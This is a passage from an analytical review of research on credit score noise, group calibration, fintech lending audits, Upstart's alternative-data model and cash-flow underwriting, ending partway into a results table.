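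Two differences between the studies help reconcile these results. Albanesi and Vamossy's model was much more accurate than the score it replaced, while Blattner and Nelson's models performed about as well as the score they replaced, so they were a weaker test of what a better formula could do. Also, one study included everyone with a credit file and the other only mortgage applicants. Some scores evidently miss useful information in thin files that a flexible model can use. But even Albanesi and Vamossy's model left 40% or more of each gap, and both teams found that the same variables matter to much the same degree in every group. Closing the rest of the gaps probably requires new information about the borrower.

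### What more precise scores would change

To estimate what the noise costs, Blattner and Nelson built a model of a mortgage lender who combines an imprecise score with what is already known about applicants in general. In its simplest form, with the score as the only source of information, the lender's best estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = (s × score + a × group average) / (s + a)

Here s is the precision of the score (1 divided by the variance of its noise), and a is 1 divided by the variance of true risk within the group. When the score is noisy, s is small and every estimate stays close to the group average, so an unusually safe applicant is rated only slightly safer than that average. Blattner and Nelson estimated that the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that of other applicants, which makes the variance nearly five times as large and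 s about a fifth as large.

They also needed to know how much lenders learned from all their information together, including income and down payment. The better lenders can separate risks, the riskier the last person they approve should be compared with the average borrower. To measure that person's risk, Blattner and Nelson used the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law under which regulators examine whether banks lend in lower-income areas. Banks lend more there just before an examination, and the default rate on the extra loans gives the risk of the last borrowers approved. It was 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, so lenders were applying about the same standard to both.

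At the estimated levels of noise in credit scores, lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others. When Blattner and Nelson made minority applicants' scores as precise as everyone else's, without changing their underlying risk, minority approvals rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half the gap in approval rates. Nearly half of the increase came from safe applicants whom lenders had rejected because of noise in their scores.

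For low-income applicants, the same change raised approvals by only 0.8 points, partly because better scores also identified risky applicants whom lenders had been approving by mistake. The paper's main claim, that equal precision would cut disparities by about half, is therefore much more accurate for minority approvals than for low-income ones.

The simulation covers refinancing loans and leaves out interest rates. The examinations shifted lending to low-income borrowers less reliably than lending to minority borrowers, so the low-income estimate is weaker. The simulated lender also uses the average risk of the applicant's group, which a real lender cannot lawfully do with race. The 8 points are best read as a rough measure of how much thin information could matter. In a further simulation, lenders who used only the credit score rejected even more safe minority and low-income applicants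 relative to other groups, which suggests that the other facts in a mortgage application already offset some of the noise in the score.

### Who falls behind more often at the same score

Calibration is harder to check than noise, because credit files do not record race or family background. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit bureau records for more than 25 million Americans to census responses and tax returns. This gave them self-reported race and parents' income, so they did not have to infer either.

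They took each person's VantageScore 4.0 in 2016 and checked whether the person fell 90 days behind on any account by 2020. The table shows the results for people with a score of 650, near the boundary between near-prime and prime.

| Group | Fell 90 days behind within four years |
|---|---|
| Black | 61% |
| Hispanic | 52% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 51% |
| White | 47% |
| Asian | 39% |
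| Parents in the lowest fifth by income | 54% |
| Parents in the highest fifth by income | 43% |

The percentages would be equal if the score were calibrated for each group, but it understates the risk of Black borrowers and of people from low-income families, relative to others with the same score. Bakker and colleagues estimated that taking account of race in the score would widen the average gap between Black and White Americans from about 100 points to about 130, if repayment stayed the same.

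The percentages are high because they include unpaid phone, utility and medical bills that went to collection agencies, and because they cover four years, while the score is designed to predict two. Most of these people might not have defaulted on a new car loan or mortgage, and lenders usually consider more than the score. The differences between groups are more informative than the percentages themselves.

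The error is largest among young borrowers. Black 25-year-olds were 23% more likely to fall behind on payments than White 25-year-olds with the same score. The gap shrinks by age 30, as missed payments appear in their credit files, but never disappears.

VantageScore's owner had reached the opposite conclusion about the same score in 2022, using the racial makeup of each person's ZIP code in place of individual race. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and found that it came mainly from using ZIP codes. Many Black people live in mostly White areas and many White people live in mostly Black areas, so comparing areas blurs the difference between the two groups. The researchers also built their own predictions from the credit files and found broadly similar patterns, so the error seems to come more from the information in the files than from one company's formula.

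### How the same score can seem biased in both directions

Bakker and colleagues found that score gaps remain even among people who later had the same repayment outcome. Among those who did not fall 90 days behind between 2016 and 2020, White people had an average score of 735 in 2016, while Black people averaged 75 points less and Hispanic people 36 points less. People from the lowest-income fifth of families averaged 41 points less than those from the highest-income fifth.

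The gap is smaller but remains among people with spotless records both before and after they were scored. *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis article on an earlier version of the research, reports that 25-year-old Black consumers with such records scored more than 30 points below comparable White consumers. That gap shrinks by more than half by middle age.

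An invented example shows how a score can understate a group's risk and still penalise its members who repay. Groups A and B have 10,000 people each. Everyone is either safe, with a 2% chance of default, or risky, with a 20% chance. Group A has 8,000 safe people and group B has 5,000. A score labels each person safe or risky and is right for 80% of the people in each group.

| Group and score | People | Defaulted | Default rate | Repaid |
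|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high score | 6,800 | 208 | 3.1% | 6,592 |
| A, low score | 3,200 | 352 | 11.0% | 2,848 |
| B, high score | 5,000 | 280 | 5.6% | 4,720 |
| B, low score | 5,000 | 820 | 16.4% | 4,180 |

If group B has more risky people than group A, a noisy score understates group B's risk even though the formula treats everyone alike. More of the people who get a high score by mistake belong to group B, so its members default more often than others with the same score. Blattner and Nelson found the same thing in simulations and warned that unequal default rates at a given score do not show that the score is biased for or against anyone. Noise alone can produce these differences when groups differ in underlying risk.

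But a lender that approves only high scores would reject 47% of the people in group B who would have repaid, compared with 30% of those in group A. Researchers who ask for equal error rates object to this gap, and both complaints about the score are true.

Fixing the first problem makes the second one worse. With a single estimate for each score, based on both groups together, the average estimate among people who repay is 7.2% in group A and 8.9% in group B. If the lender instead used the actual default rate for each group and score, the estimates for the two scores would be 3.1% and 11.0% in group A and 5.6% and 16.4% in group B. The average among people who repay would be 5.5% in group A and 10.7% in group B.

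This conflict does not depend on the numbers in the example. Let d be a group's default rate, x the average risk estimate among its members who default, and y the average among those who repay. If the estimates are calibrated, the group's overall average estimate must equal its default rate:

d × x + (1 − d) × y = d

If a model is calibrated, a group's default rate d equals y / (1 − x + y), where x is the average default probability the model gives the group's defaulters and y is the average it gives the group's repayers. Two groups with the same x and the same y must therefore have the same default rate. When their default rates differ, no calibrated model can match both averages across the groups unless it predicts every outcome perfectly, with x = 1 and y = 0. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg is known for this result, which Horwich cites.

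Less noise in the score would do more to correct the understatement of group B's risk than to narrow the gap in how often repayers get low scores. If the score in the example labelled everyone correctly, people with high scores would default at 2% in both groups, so it would no longer understate group B's risk. But 45% of group B's repayers would still have low scores, compared with 17% of group A's, because four out of five risky people repay and group B has a larger share of risky people. That gap would disappear only if the underlying risks were different or if lenders could predict which risky people will repay.

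### A profit audit of a fintech lender

Lenders price loans on far more than a credit score, so an error in the score may not affect the price. Coots and colleagues could check this because the online platform they audited gave them repayment data for its 79,251 loans and every input to its risk model.

They used the profit test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed in the 1950s. They pooled the monthly payments from each group's loans to find the group's yearly return. For example, a group that borrows $1,000 and repays $561 at the end of each of two years gives the lender a yearly return of about 8%. Because the return is based on what the lender collected, it reflects missed payments as well as the interest rate.

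| Group | Average APR | Default rate | Yearly return to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |

Black and Hispanic borrowers paid almost the same rate, but Black borrowers defaulted more often. Men and women also paid almost the same rate, but women defaulted less often. Given how often they defaulted, Black borrowers and men got favourable rates, and women paid too much.

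The platform's preference for higher returns on riskier loans, which would make a safer group less profitable, doesn't explain the gaps for Black borrowers and men. Coots and colleagues considered this explanation, but both groups were among the riskier ones, and the platform's own profit targets for them were among the highest. Accurate pricing would have made their loans slightly more profitable than others.

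The other possibility was that men and Black borrowers shopped around more and accepted only bargains. The gaps remained when the researchers used applications from 2021 to 2023 to predict the return if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer. This check is less certain because the predictions were based on people who took loans and may not hold for those who declined them.

### What a model with race and sex would change

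The platform did not share its own risk estimates, so Coots and colleagues built a substitute by training an XGBoost model on the platform's inputs, without race or sex. They estimated each loan's risk with a version of the model that had not been trained on that loan. The estimates matched actual default rates for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men, but were clearly too low for Black borrowers and slightly too high for women.

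The platform's model probably made the same errors as the substitute, although the two may not behave alike. The platform's interest rates should rise with its own risk estimates, so if those estimates were accurate, people who paid the same rate should have defaulted about equally often. But at any given APR, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

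The researchers then added the estimated probabilities of each borrower's race and sex to the model. The new model's estimates matched default rates for every group. Its AUC was 0.667, compared with 0.665 for the blind model, so comparing AUCs would hardly have revealed the problem.

Coots and colleagues estimated what would happen if the platform used the model with race and sex:

| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average APR |
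|---|---|---|
| Black | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | about +1 point | little change |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | little change |

An extra 0.8 percentage points of interest would cost the average Black borrower roughly $130 in total on a three-year loan of about $8,700. Losing the loan would matter more to the people affected.

According to Coots and colleagues, a lender could not lawfully use a model that considers race or sex, because that would be disparate treatment. But the blind model's price differences could count as disparate impact. In this case, the ban on using sex makes women pay more than their risk warrants, while the ban on using race lowers the price for Black borrowers.

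A lender could in principle avoid the dilemma by finding the information missing from the credit file, but nobody knows what it is. Coots and colleagues suggest that some borrowers can turn to family or friends in a crisis while others with the same income cannot. Bakker and colleagues found in surveys that such help plays some role, but thought it unlikely to explain the whole difference. They also found that income and wealth account for at most 10% to 35% of the repayment gaps by race, class and hometown. Parents' credit scores alone explained about a third, but a lender could hardly use them without penalising people for their background.

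### How far the audit's results extend

The audit covers one platform. Many of its borrowers were still repaying their 2019 loans when the pandemic began, so part of the gap in profits may reflect how different groups were affected by the pandemic and the relief programmes, neither of which a model could have predicted. If so, the gap is a less reliable guide to how the platform prices loans in ordinary years.

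The platform could not infer race for 15% of borrowers, and errors in its other inferences may make the gap in returns look smaller than it is. These errors are unlikely to have created the gap, since Bakker and colleagues used people's own answers about race and found risk misjudged in the same direction in a much larger population.

A profit test covers only people who got loans, so Coots and colleagues present their results as evidence about pricing alone. They found that Black borrowers received favourable rates, but the platform could still have wrongly refused other Black applicants.

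## Did alternative data open credit to people whom scores turned away?

To tell apart applicants with identical credit files, a lender needs information outside those files. Of about 258 million American adults, 7 million have no credit history and another 25 million have files too thin to score, according to the Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025). A further 63 million have subprime scores.

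The main American test case is Upstart, an online platform founded in 2012. Partner banks and credit unions make the loans, and Upstart's model prices them. The model uses credit reports along with alternative data such as an applicant's education and work history, and by 2020 it had more than 800 variables. Applicants are rejected if their interest rate would exceed the lender's limit, which is never more than 35.99% APR.

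### What the consumer bureau published

In 2017 the CFPB gave Upstart a "no-action letter", which meant that the bureau's staff did not intend to pursue the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act over its model. In return, Upstart had to compare the model with a hypothetical one that used traditional application and credit file data and no machine learning. The bureau published the results in 2019 in *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter*.

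Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the traditional model, and the average APR on approved loans was 16% lower. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group that Upstart tested. The model approved about twice as many applicants with FICO credit scores from 620 to 660, and 32% more applicants under 25. Among people with incomes under $50,000, approvals rose only 13%.

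The CFPB warned that Upstart had run these simulations itself and that the bureau had not replicated them. The figures also combine the effects of the new data and machine learning.

When Upstart applied for a second letter in 2020, it reported that its model had cut APRs by 3.57 percentage points in 2018, which implies a fall from about 22% to 19%. For 2019, it reported 44% more approvals and a cut of 4.79 points. The bureau granted the second letter. In April 2022, Upstart told the bureau that it planned to add a significant number of new variables, and asked to end the arrangement so that it would not have to wait for a review.

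### A comparison model with seven inputs

Upstart also publishes its own annual comparison. In its *2025 Access to Credit Report*, Upstart reports that its model approves 41% more applicants than a traditional model, with APRs 33% lower, and 52% more Black applicants, with APRs 32% lower.

The traditional model in this comparison has seven inputs, which Upstart's *2024 Access to Credit Report* (2025) lists: FICO score, debt-to-income ratio, loan amount, number of credit accounts, number of recent credit inquiries, monthly income, and months since the oldest account opened. It is a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates the risk of default at each point in a loan's life:

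risk of default at time t = typical risk at time t × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₇x₇)

Each x is an input and each b is its weight. Like a scorecard, the model can't find interactions between inputs. Upstart trains it on past loans from its platform, then adjusts its predictions so that the overall level of risk is about the same as in the predictions of Upstart's own model. Upstart then runs both models on everyone who applied during the year.

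The two headline figures come from different comparisons. For approvals, Upstart counts how many applicants each model would offer a loan. For prices, it compares average APRs on five-year loans when both models approve the same share of applicants. Matching the approval rates is sensible, because a model that accepted everyone the other did at the same APRs, plus some riskier people at the maximum APR, would have a higher average although nobody paid more. But it means that Upstart did not measure the 33% lower APRs on the 41% larger group of borrowers.

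The results have varied a great deal from year to year:

| Applications from | More approvals, all | Lower APR, all | More approvals, Black applicants | More approvals, Hispanic applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as first published | 44% | 36% | 35% | 46% |
| 2022, corrected | 93% | 43% | 91% | 110% |
| 2023 | 101% | 38% | 116% | 123% |
| 2024 | 43% | 33% | 52% | 57% |
| 2025 | 41% | 33% | 52% | 46% |

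The first row comes from Upstart's *2022 Access to Credit Report* (2023). In its *2023 Access to Credit Report* (2024), the company said it had miscalibrated the traditional model, which had made that model look too good. Correcting the error more than doubled the gain in approvals, with no change to Upstart's own model. The gain then fell from 101% to 43% between 2023 and 2024, although the seven inputs and the description of the method stayed the same. Upstart does not explain the drop.

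A comparison model's calibration matters so much because of the price limit. If the model overstates everyone's risk, it pushes many applicants' prices above 36% and refuses them, so any competing model seems to expand credit. How well the comparison model ranks people also matters. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 250 each with default risks of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the price limit means a lender can accept a risk of at most 23%. A model that separates all four groups approves 500 people. A weak comparison model that identifies only the safest 250 would give the other 750 their average risk of 30% and refuse them, so the better model would approve 100% more people. If the comparison model could also identify 150 of the people with a 20% risk, it would approve 400, and the better model's gain would drop to 25%.

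A model with seven inputs is a weak benchmark. Machine learning raised approvals at the strictest cutoff by just under 4% over Zhao and Cochran's much more detailed scorecards, which used the same data. Some of the difference between that 4% and Upstart's 41% must come from Upstart's extra data and riskier applicants, but the published figures do not show how much. Upstart says industry participants and consultants confirmed that the seven inputs are representative of a traditional model. That may be true of many lenders, in which case 41% would be a reasonable estimate of the gain over their models, but not of the gain over a good scorecard.

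The gap in approval rates can widen even when approvals grow by a larger percentage for Black applicants. If the traditional model approved 30% of all applicants and 20% of Black applicants, gains of 41% and 52% would raise those rates to 42.3% and 30.4%, widening the gap from 10 points to about 12.

### The "invisible primes"

*Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) uses anonymised records that Upstart provided on its applicants from 2014 to early 2021, with later credit reports for both the people it accepted and those it refused. Carmichael worked at Upstart, and the researchers say their agreement with the company protected their independence.

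The researchers compared Upstart's decisions with those of a traditional model that the company had developed in coordination with the CFPB. That model was a logistic regression on more than 1,400 credit report variables, plus income and loan amount, which made it a much stronger benchmark than the seven-input model. It would have refused about 25% of Upstart's borrowers with scores below 660. The researchers also had the rule used by a bank with $200 billion in assets, a simple grid of credit score and debt-to-income ratio, which would have refused all of those borrowers.

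The study's best-known result changed as the researchers revised it. In the February 2022 version, Di Maggio and colleagues estimated that the traditional model would have refused 60% of Upstart's borrowers with scores below 640. By December the figure was 70%. According to the abstract of *Invisible Primes*, the version accepted by *Management Science*, Upstart approves 15% to 30% of the low-score applicants whom traditional models reject.

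The last figure and the earlier one could both be true because they measure different things. Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply. The traditional model refuses 900 of them, and Upstart approves 200, of whom 140 are among the 900. The traditional model would then have refused 70% of Upstart's low-score borrowers, while Upstart approved about 16% of the people the traditional model refused. The published figure is the second kind, which is more useful for judging how much alternative data widened access to credit. It means that Upstart also turned away 70% to 85% of the low-score applicants whom the traditional model rejected.

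Most of the people who got loans because of the new model were what Di Maggio and colleagues call invisible primes, borrowers with low scores and short credit histories who are nevertheless unlikely to default. They tended to have advanced degrees and salaried jobs, and Upstart offered them lower rates than the traditional model would have. The gains were larger in counties with more minority residents, renters and immigrants, though county averages are weak evidence of which residents got the loans.

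#### Data or model?

Di Maggio and colleagues tested whether the data or the algorithm mattered more by adding six kinds of alternative data to the traditional model: education, employment type, industry, loan purpose, and the applicant's device and technology. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.64, and Upstart's random forest model reached 0.66. They concluded that about two-thirds of the improvement came from the data and one-third from the algorithm. Some of that last third may also come from data, because Upstart's model used many more variables than the six.

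All three figures are far below the score of about 0.87 for an ordinary scorecard in Zhao and Cochran's study. One reason is that they cover only loans that Upstart made, after it had used its model to screen out the applicants with the highest predicted risk.

In the published version, most of the gain among invisible primes comes from the alternative data, and the more sophisticated model adds some benefit for people with fuller credit reports. This agrees with Zhao and Cochran's finding that the flexible model helped people with informative files far more than the extra data did.

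Education was the most important of the non-traditional variables. With the credit report held constant, it could change Upstart's estimate of a borrower's default risk by up to 4.2 percentage points, when the average estimate was 22%. The type of device or technology the applicant used could change the estimate by 4.7 points, and the type of job by 2.8.

#### Was the credit score really uninformative?

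Among Upstart's borrowers, people with scores of 620 defaulted about as often as people with scores of 660. Di Maggio and colleagues take this as a sign that scores are a poor guide to creditworthiness in this range, but Upstart's selection of borrowers is a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern. Suppose 30% of low-score applicants and 80% of high-score applicants are safe, with a 10% chance of default, and the rest are risky, with a 40% chance. The score is then a good guide to risk among applicants, but a lender that can identify the safe ones and lends only to them will see a 10% default rate at every score. Among applicants whom Upstart refused, the score did predict credit card defaults, with the likelihood of default about 5% lower at a score of 700 than at 620.

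This could also weaken the model described in Upstart's annual reports. Upstart trains the model on its own loans, so it may learn to give the credit score too little weight. Adjusting the overall level of predicted risk afterwards would not correct the model's ranking of borrowers.

#### Who was left out

Some applicants whom Upstart refused would have qualified for a loan under the traditional model. Compared with the people only Upstart approved, they were older, had longer credit histories, and were less likely to have been to college or applied on a computer. Upstart may have been right to refuse them. Di Maggio and colleagues followed refused applicants who got a personal loan elsewhere within three months. A year after applying, they were doing worse financially than Upstart's borrowers, and this was true at both high and low credit scores. The other lenders may have charged them more,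 however, which could explain some of the difference.

The study excludes loans for which Upstart had no traditional credit score, which reduced the sample from more than 900,000 to 770,523. The average borrower in the remaining sample had a score of 653, an income of $67,000 and 18 accounts on file. So the evidence that alternative data help people with poor scores is much stronger than the evidence that they help people with no score.

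### Paying more for having gone to Howard

In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, a US advocacy group, started a dispute over the use of education data by publishing *Educational Redlining*, a report named after the practice of refusing mortgages in Black neighbourhoods. The group requested student loan refinancing prices from Upstart for a hypothetical graduate, changing only the university. According to its *New Report Finds Educational Redlining Penalizes Borrowers Who Attended Community Colleges*, a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would pay $3,499 more over five years, or about $58 a month, than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. KPBS (2020) reported that the loan was for $30,000. A graduate of New Mexico State University's Las Cruces campus, which has many Hispanic students, would also pay more. The group found a similar penalty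 at the bank Wells Fargo, which charged a community college student $1,134 more on a $10,000 loan than a student at a four-year college.

Our Weekly (2020) reported that both lenders disagreed with the group's assessment. In its application to the CFPB later that year, Upstart argued that education and job history add to the usual information without replacing it, and that they are correlated with people's ability and willingness to repay. It also argued that its model gave historically underserved groups more approvals and lower rates than traditional models did.

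Upstart's figures don't refute the test's result, because the annual reports compare two models, while the test compares two people under one model. A model can approve more Howard graduates than a seven-input model would, and charge them less, and still charge them more than NYU graduates with the same finances. However, a handful of hypothetical applicants cannot show how large the effect was across all of Upstart's customers, and a price difference alone does not show whether the two universities' graduates repay equally well.

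Di Maggio and colleagues found that Upstart earned a higher return on borrowers with advanced degrees than on others with the same credit score. By the profit test, the model was charging highly educated borrowers too much for their risk, so it gave education less weight than their repayment justified. This finding concerns the level of education and does not show that the name of the university predicts repayment once the lender knows the degree, job and income.

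A group of US senators asked Upstart and five other companies how they used such data. In a review published by Senator Warren's office, they objected to Upstart's use of the average test scores of a university's incoming students, because minority students disproportionately attend universities with lower scores. In a July 2020 letter, they asked the CFPB to examine whether such practices broke the law (Senate Banking Committee, 2020).

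That December, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund agreed with Upstart on a joint review of its lending, as LDF (2020) announced. The law firm Relman Colfax conducted the review and finished in March 2024. According to a joint statement published by Upstart (2024), it found no evidence that any variable served as a close proxy for a protected characteristic, and no disparities in pricing. It had also found lower approval rates for Black applicants and looked for a fairer version of the model. The review covered later versions of the model than the one used to quote a price for the Howard graduate.

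### What fintech borrowers actually paid

Loan prices can be judged against the borrower's own risk as well as against a hypothetical traditional model. In *FinTech Lending with LowTech Pricing*, Johnson, Ben-David and colleagues (2023) compared price with risk for 2.3 million three-year personal loans from seven of the largest online lenders, including Upstart, LendingClub and Avant. They concluded that these lenders still priced mainly by FICO score.

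The clearest sign is a jump at 660, the usual boundary between prime and nonprime. Borrowers with scores of 660 to 664 paid about 17% on average, while those with scores of 655 to 659 paid about 25%. Nothing about the borrowers changes that abruptly over five points; their incomes, for example, were about the same.

To compare people further from the boundary, Johnson and colleagues estimated each borrower's chance of falling behind within a year from the score, income, loan amount and purpose, age of the oldest account, share of available credit in use, and recent inquiries. They fitted the model only to older loans, so it used only information a lender could have known at the time. Its AUC was about 0.665, and its predictions matched actual delinquency well in both segments. Nonprime borrowers paid about 7 percentage points more than prime borrowers with the same predicted risk, a premium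 of 45%. On the average loan in this group, $5,344, that comes to almost $400 in the first year.

Johnson and colleagues found little evidence that lenders charged nonprime borrowers more because they were riskier in ways the researchers' model missed. Nonprime borrowers were slightly more likely to repay early, which costs a lender interest, but allowing for this left the gap in rates unchanged. In the first months of the pandemic, when hidden weaknesses should have appeared, nonprime loans had lower delinquency rates than prime loans with the same predicted risk. A higher rate also makes a loan harder to repay, so people who pay 7 points more and fall behind no more often are probably safer to begin with.

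Among prime borrowers, an increase of one point in the predicted delinquency rate raised the interest rate by 0.89 points. Among nonprime borrowers, it raised the rate by only 0.22 points, so lenders earned the most on the safest of them and lost money on the riskiest.

Johnson and colleagues then estimated what each person would have paid if rates had reflected risk. The safest prime loans returned lenders about 5% a year whatever their exact risk, so the researchers applied that group's relationship between risk and price to everyone else. By this standard, 83% of nonprime borrowers paid too much. Those with risk similar to prime borrowers' overpaid by about 8 percentage points, or roughly $1,000 over the life of the loan. Prime borrowers in the same range of risk underpaid by about 1 point.

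Johnson and colleagues describe this as a subsidy from nonprime to prime borrowers, and from safer to riskier borrowers within each segment. They suggest that competition explains much of it. None of the large banks whose minimum scores they could find offered personal loans to people with scores below 660, partly because regulators ask for extra controls and capital for nonprime lending. Online lenders must therefore match the banks' prices above 660 but face much less competition below it. Many online lenders also sell their loans to investors, and the disclosure rules for these sales group loans by credit score band, so a lender gains little from pricing on anything else.

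It is clearer that borrowers overpaid than by how much. Johnson and colleagues could not see lenders' fees or cost of funds, and the return figures come from loans made before July 2017, when the economy was strong. Investors usually want more than 5% on riskier loans. Nonprime loans were also much smaller, so the fixed cost of making one was a larger share of the amount lent. For example, a $200 cost would be nearly 4% of a $5,344 loan but less than 2% of a $12,000 one.

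Invisible primes are the nonprime borrowers who overpay most by this calculation, since they combine a low score with a low risk. This is consistent with what Di Maggio and colleagues found, because a borrower can pay less than a traditional model would charge and still pay too much for their risk. Upstart may also differ from the other six lenders, whose loans Johnson and colleagues analysed together with its own. Di Maggio and colleagues found that Upstart did not earn less on low-score borrowers, and contrasted this with an earlier finding by Ben-David and others that the average fintech lender earned significantly more on them. Johnson and colleagues used loans that had run their course, and they note that an earlier version of *Invisible Primes* calculated returns by assuming that borrowers repaid in full after 12 months. Di Maggio and Vincent Yao reported in 2020 that the average fintech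 lender relied mostly on the credit report. Upstart's results are therefore a poor guide to fintech lenders in general.

### Digital footprints, phones and payment records

Berg, Burg, Gombović and Puri (2020) found that the traces customers left on a German online retailer's website predicted default, according to the summary by Di Maggio and colleagues. These "digital footprints" included the type of computer customers used and the channel through which they reached the site. They complemented credit bureau information, which on its own gave an AUC of 0.683, about as good as the model that Johnson and colleagues fitted to American loans.

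Almost everyone who shops online leaves such traces, including people with no credit file. The computer a person owns doesn't cause them to default. It presumably predicts default because it reflects income or habits, so using it raises the same objection as using the name of a university. Applicants can also switch devices easily. If they learned that a particular device earned a lower rate, some would borrow one, and the signal would weaken.

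According to Di Maggio and colleagues, Agarwal and others (2019) found that data from borrowers' phones and social media could substitute for credit bureau scores at a large fintech lender in India. This goes further than the German result, in which the new data supplemented the bureau's. Substitution matters most where many people have no bureau score.

Ghosh, Vallée and Zeng (2026), in *Fintech Lending and Cashless Payments*, studied a kind of data that is harder to fake: the digital payment records of small businesses in India that applied to a leading fintech lender. Businesses that took more of their payments digitally were significantly more likely to get a loan, paid lower interest rates and defaulted less often, even after controls for conventional credit scores. They explain this partly by who is willing to share the records. An owner who plans to divert money from the business has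 a reason to prefer cash, because digital records would show where the money went. The choice to be paid digitally is therefore informative in itself, and more so when a lender combines it with other information about the business. In the United States the nearest equivalent is bank-account data, which lenders have tested separately.

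## What have cash-flow underwriting tests and pilots shown?

A bank account records an applicant's income, bills and shortfalls, even if they have never borrowed. Fintech lenders began using this cash-flow data in credit decisions in the early 2010s. When Zhao and Cochran added it to credit bureau files, the approval rate at a strict cutoff rose by only half a percentage point, but few consumers in their sample had thin credit files. Studies of lenders that already use cash-flow data include more of the people and small firms it might help.

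### From bank statement to model input

The applicant gives permission, usually online. A data aggregator, a company that connects to accounts at many banks, then retrieves the transactions for the lender. Plaid does this for one of the two lenders in *Sharpening the Focus* (Howell, Matsumoto and Cochran, 2025), a FinRegLab study of small-business loans. The other lender uses Ocrolus, which turns bank statements into structured data. Lenders to small firms commonly look at three months of transactions and rarely more than six.

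Software uses each transaction's date, amount and short text label to separate money coming in from money going out, and sales or wages from other deposits. Borrowed money looks like revenue unless the software removes it, so Howell and colleagues measured deposits net of new debt. They also flagged firms with merchant cash advances, an expensive form of borrowing that lenders collect through daily withdrawals.

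Suppose two cafés each show $60,000 in deposits over three months. The first took in $20,000, $21,000 and $19,000. The second shows $30,000, $8,000 and $22,000, but $10,000 of the first month's deposits was a loan. Its sales were therefore $20,000, $8,000 and $22,000, an average of about $16,700 a month. A lender can compare how steady the two cafés' sales are with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of monthly sales / average monthly sales

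It is 5% for the first café and 45% for the second. The lender can also calculate the average and lowest balance, the ratio of money out to money in, the number of overdrafts, and how often the account ended a day close to zero. Howell and colleagues gave their model 24 such features.

A credit report contains none of these facts. It lists debts and whether the borrower paid them, so someone who lost half their income last month but is still paying the credit card looks the same as before. Even more is missing for a small business, because lenders usually rely on the owner's personal credit score, which measures how the owner handled personal debts and gives little information about how the firm is doing now. In a bank survey that Howell and colleagues cite, 59% of large banks ranked that score as the most important factor in smaller business loans.

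More American households also have bank accounts than have the kinds of credit that lenders normally report to the bureaus. In a 2017 federal survey, 94% had a checking or savings account, and about 80% had a credit product of that kind.

### Six lenders to people with little or no credit history

The first large independent test was FinRegLab's *The Use of Cash-Flow Data in Underwriting Credit* (2019). Six non-bank companies took part: Accion, Brigit, Kabbage, LendUp, Oportun and Petal. Their products ranged from cash advances of up to $250, due at the next payday, to business credit lines of up to $250,000. The consultancy Charles River Associates analysed records of more than 90,000 loans from five of the companies, and the sixth supplied its own analysis of more than 20,000 loans. FinRegLab did not say which results came from which company.

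The companies measured default differently and served different customers, so the researchers analysed each one separately. For four of the five that supplied loan records, the cash-flow measures alone had AUCs from 0.592 to 0.725. The fifth, which had few late payments to learn from, had an AUC of 0.572. In the sixth company's own analysis, its cash-flow measure had an AUC of 0.532, barely better than guessing, and the debt-to-income ratio had an AUC of 0.513. The value of the data evidently depends much on what a lender extracts from it and on who its customers are.

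Data from four companies allowed a comparison of cash-flow measures with traditional credit information. At three, the cash-flow measures predicted default at least as well. At the fourth, the better of two cash-flow models scored 0.688, compared with 0.720 for the traditional model and 0.758 for a model that used both kinds of data. Models that used both also did best at the other three companies.

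The data helped because it separated borrowers with similar credit scores. The researchers sorted each company's borrowers into bands by traditional score or model, then by cash-flow measure within each band. At three of the four companies, borrowers with weaker cash flow generally defaulted more often than others in the same band, even when their traditional scores were high.

The companies had already screened all these borrowers, and the traditional scores were generic, with some designed to predict a different kind of default. The comparison therefore doesn't show that bank data could replace a good credit file for the general population.

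At three companies, between 45% and 50% of borrowers had traditional scores below about 650. At one company, more than half of the borrowers had fewer than two open accounts on their credit reports. These figures show that the companies lent to people whom banks often refuse. They cannot show that cash-flow data led to this lending, because the companies had set out to serve such customers and also used other information.

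#### The fair-lending test

The researchers could infer race or ethnicity for borrowers at four companies and sex at three. The cash-flow measures ranked borrowers by risk about equally well in each group, and at least as well as traditional scores did. FinRegLab took this as a sign that the data were not a stand-in for race or sex, and that using them did not create a disparate impact.

The test does not fully support the second conclusion. A model can rank borrowers well within a group and still be miscalibrated for that group, and such miscalibration was barely visible in the AUCs that Coots and colleagues compared. The test also does not cover prices. FinRegLab acknowledged that it could not calculate how the cash-flow measures changed approval rates for each group, because the companies did not share their full models.

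### Small firms with young businesses and low-score owners

The 2025 study has fewer lenders but compares the same two models on all their loans. It covers 38,021 loans that two anonymous online lenders made between 2015 and early 2024. About 17% defaulted, defined here as the lender writing off or modifying the loan or the borrower falling more than 60 days behind. One lender relied mainly on a risk model and the other on human underwriters. Both required at least a year in business and a minimum personal credit score, 600 at one and 660 at the other.

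Howell and colleagues trained two random forests to predict default. The baseline model used the owner's FICO score, the loan amount, and facts about the firm such as its age, size, industry and state. The second model added the bank-statement features. They trained both models on 80% of the loans, tested them on the rest, and repeated this on 100 resampled datasets. In the table, young firms are under five years old and low scores are below 700.

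| Group | Default rate | AUC, baseline | AUC with bank data | Gain |
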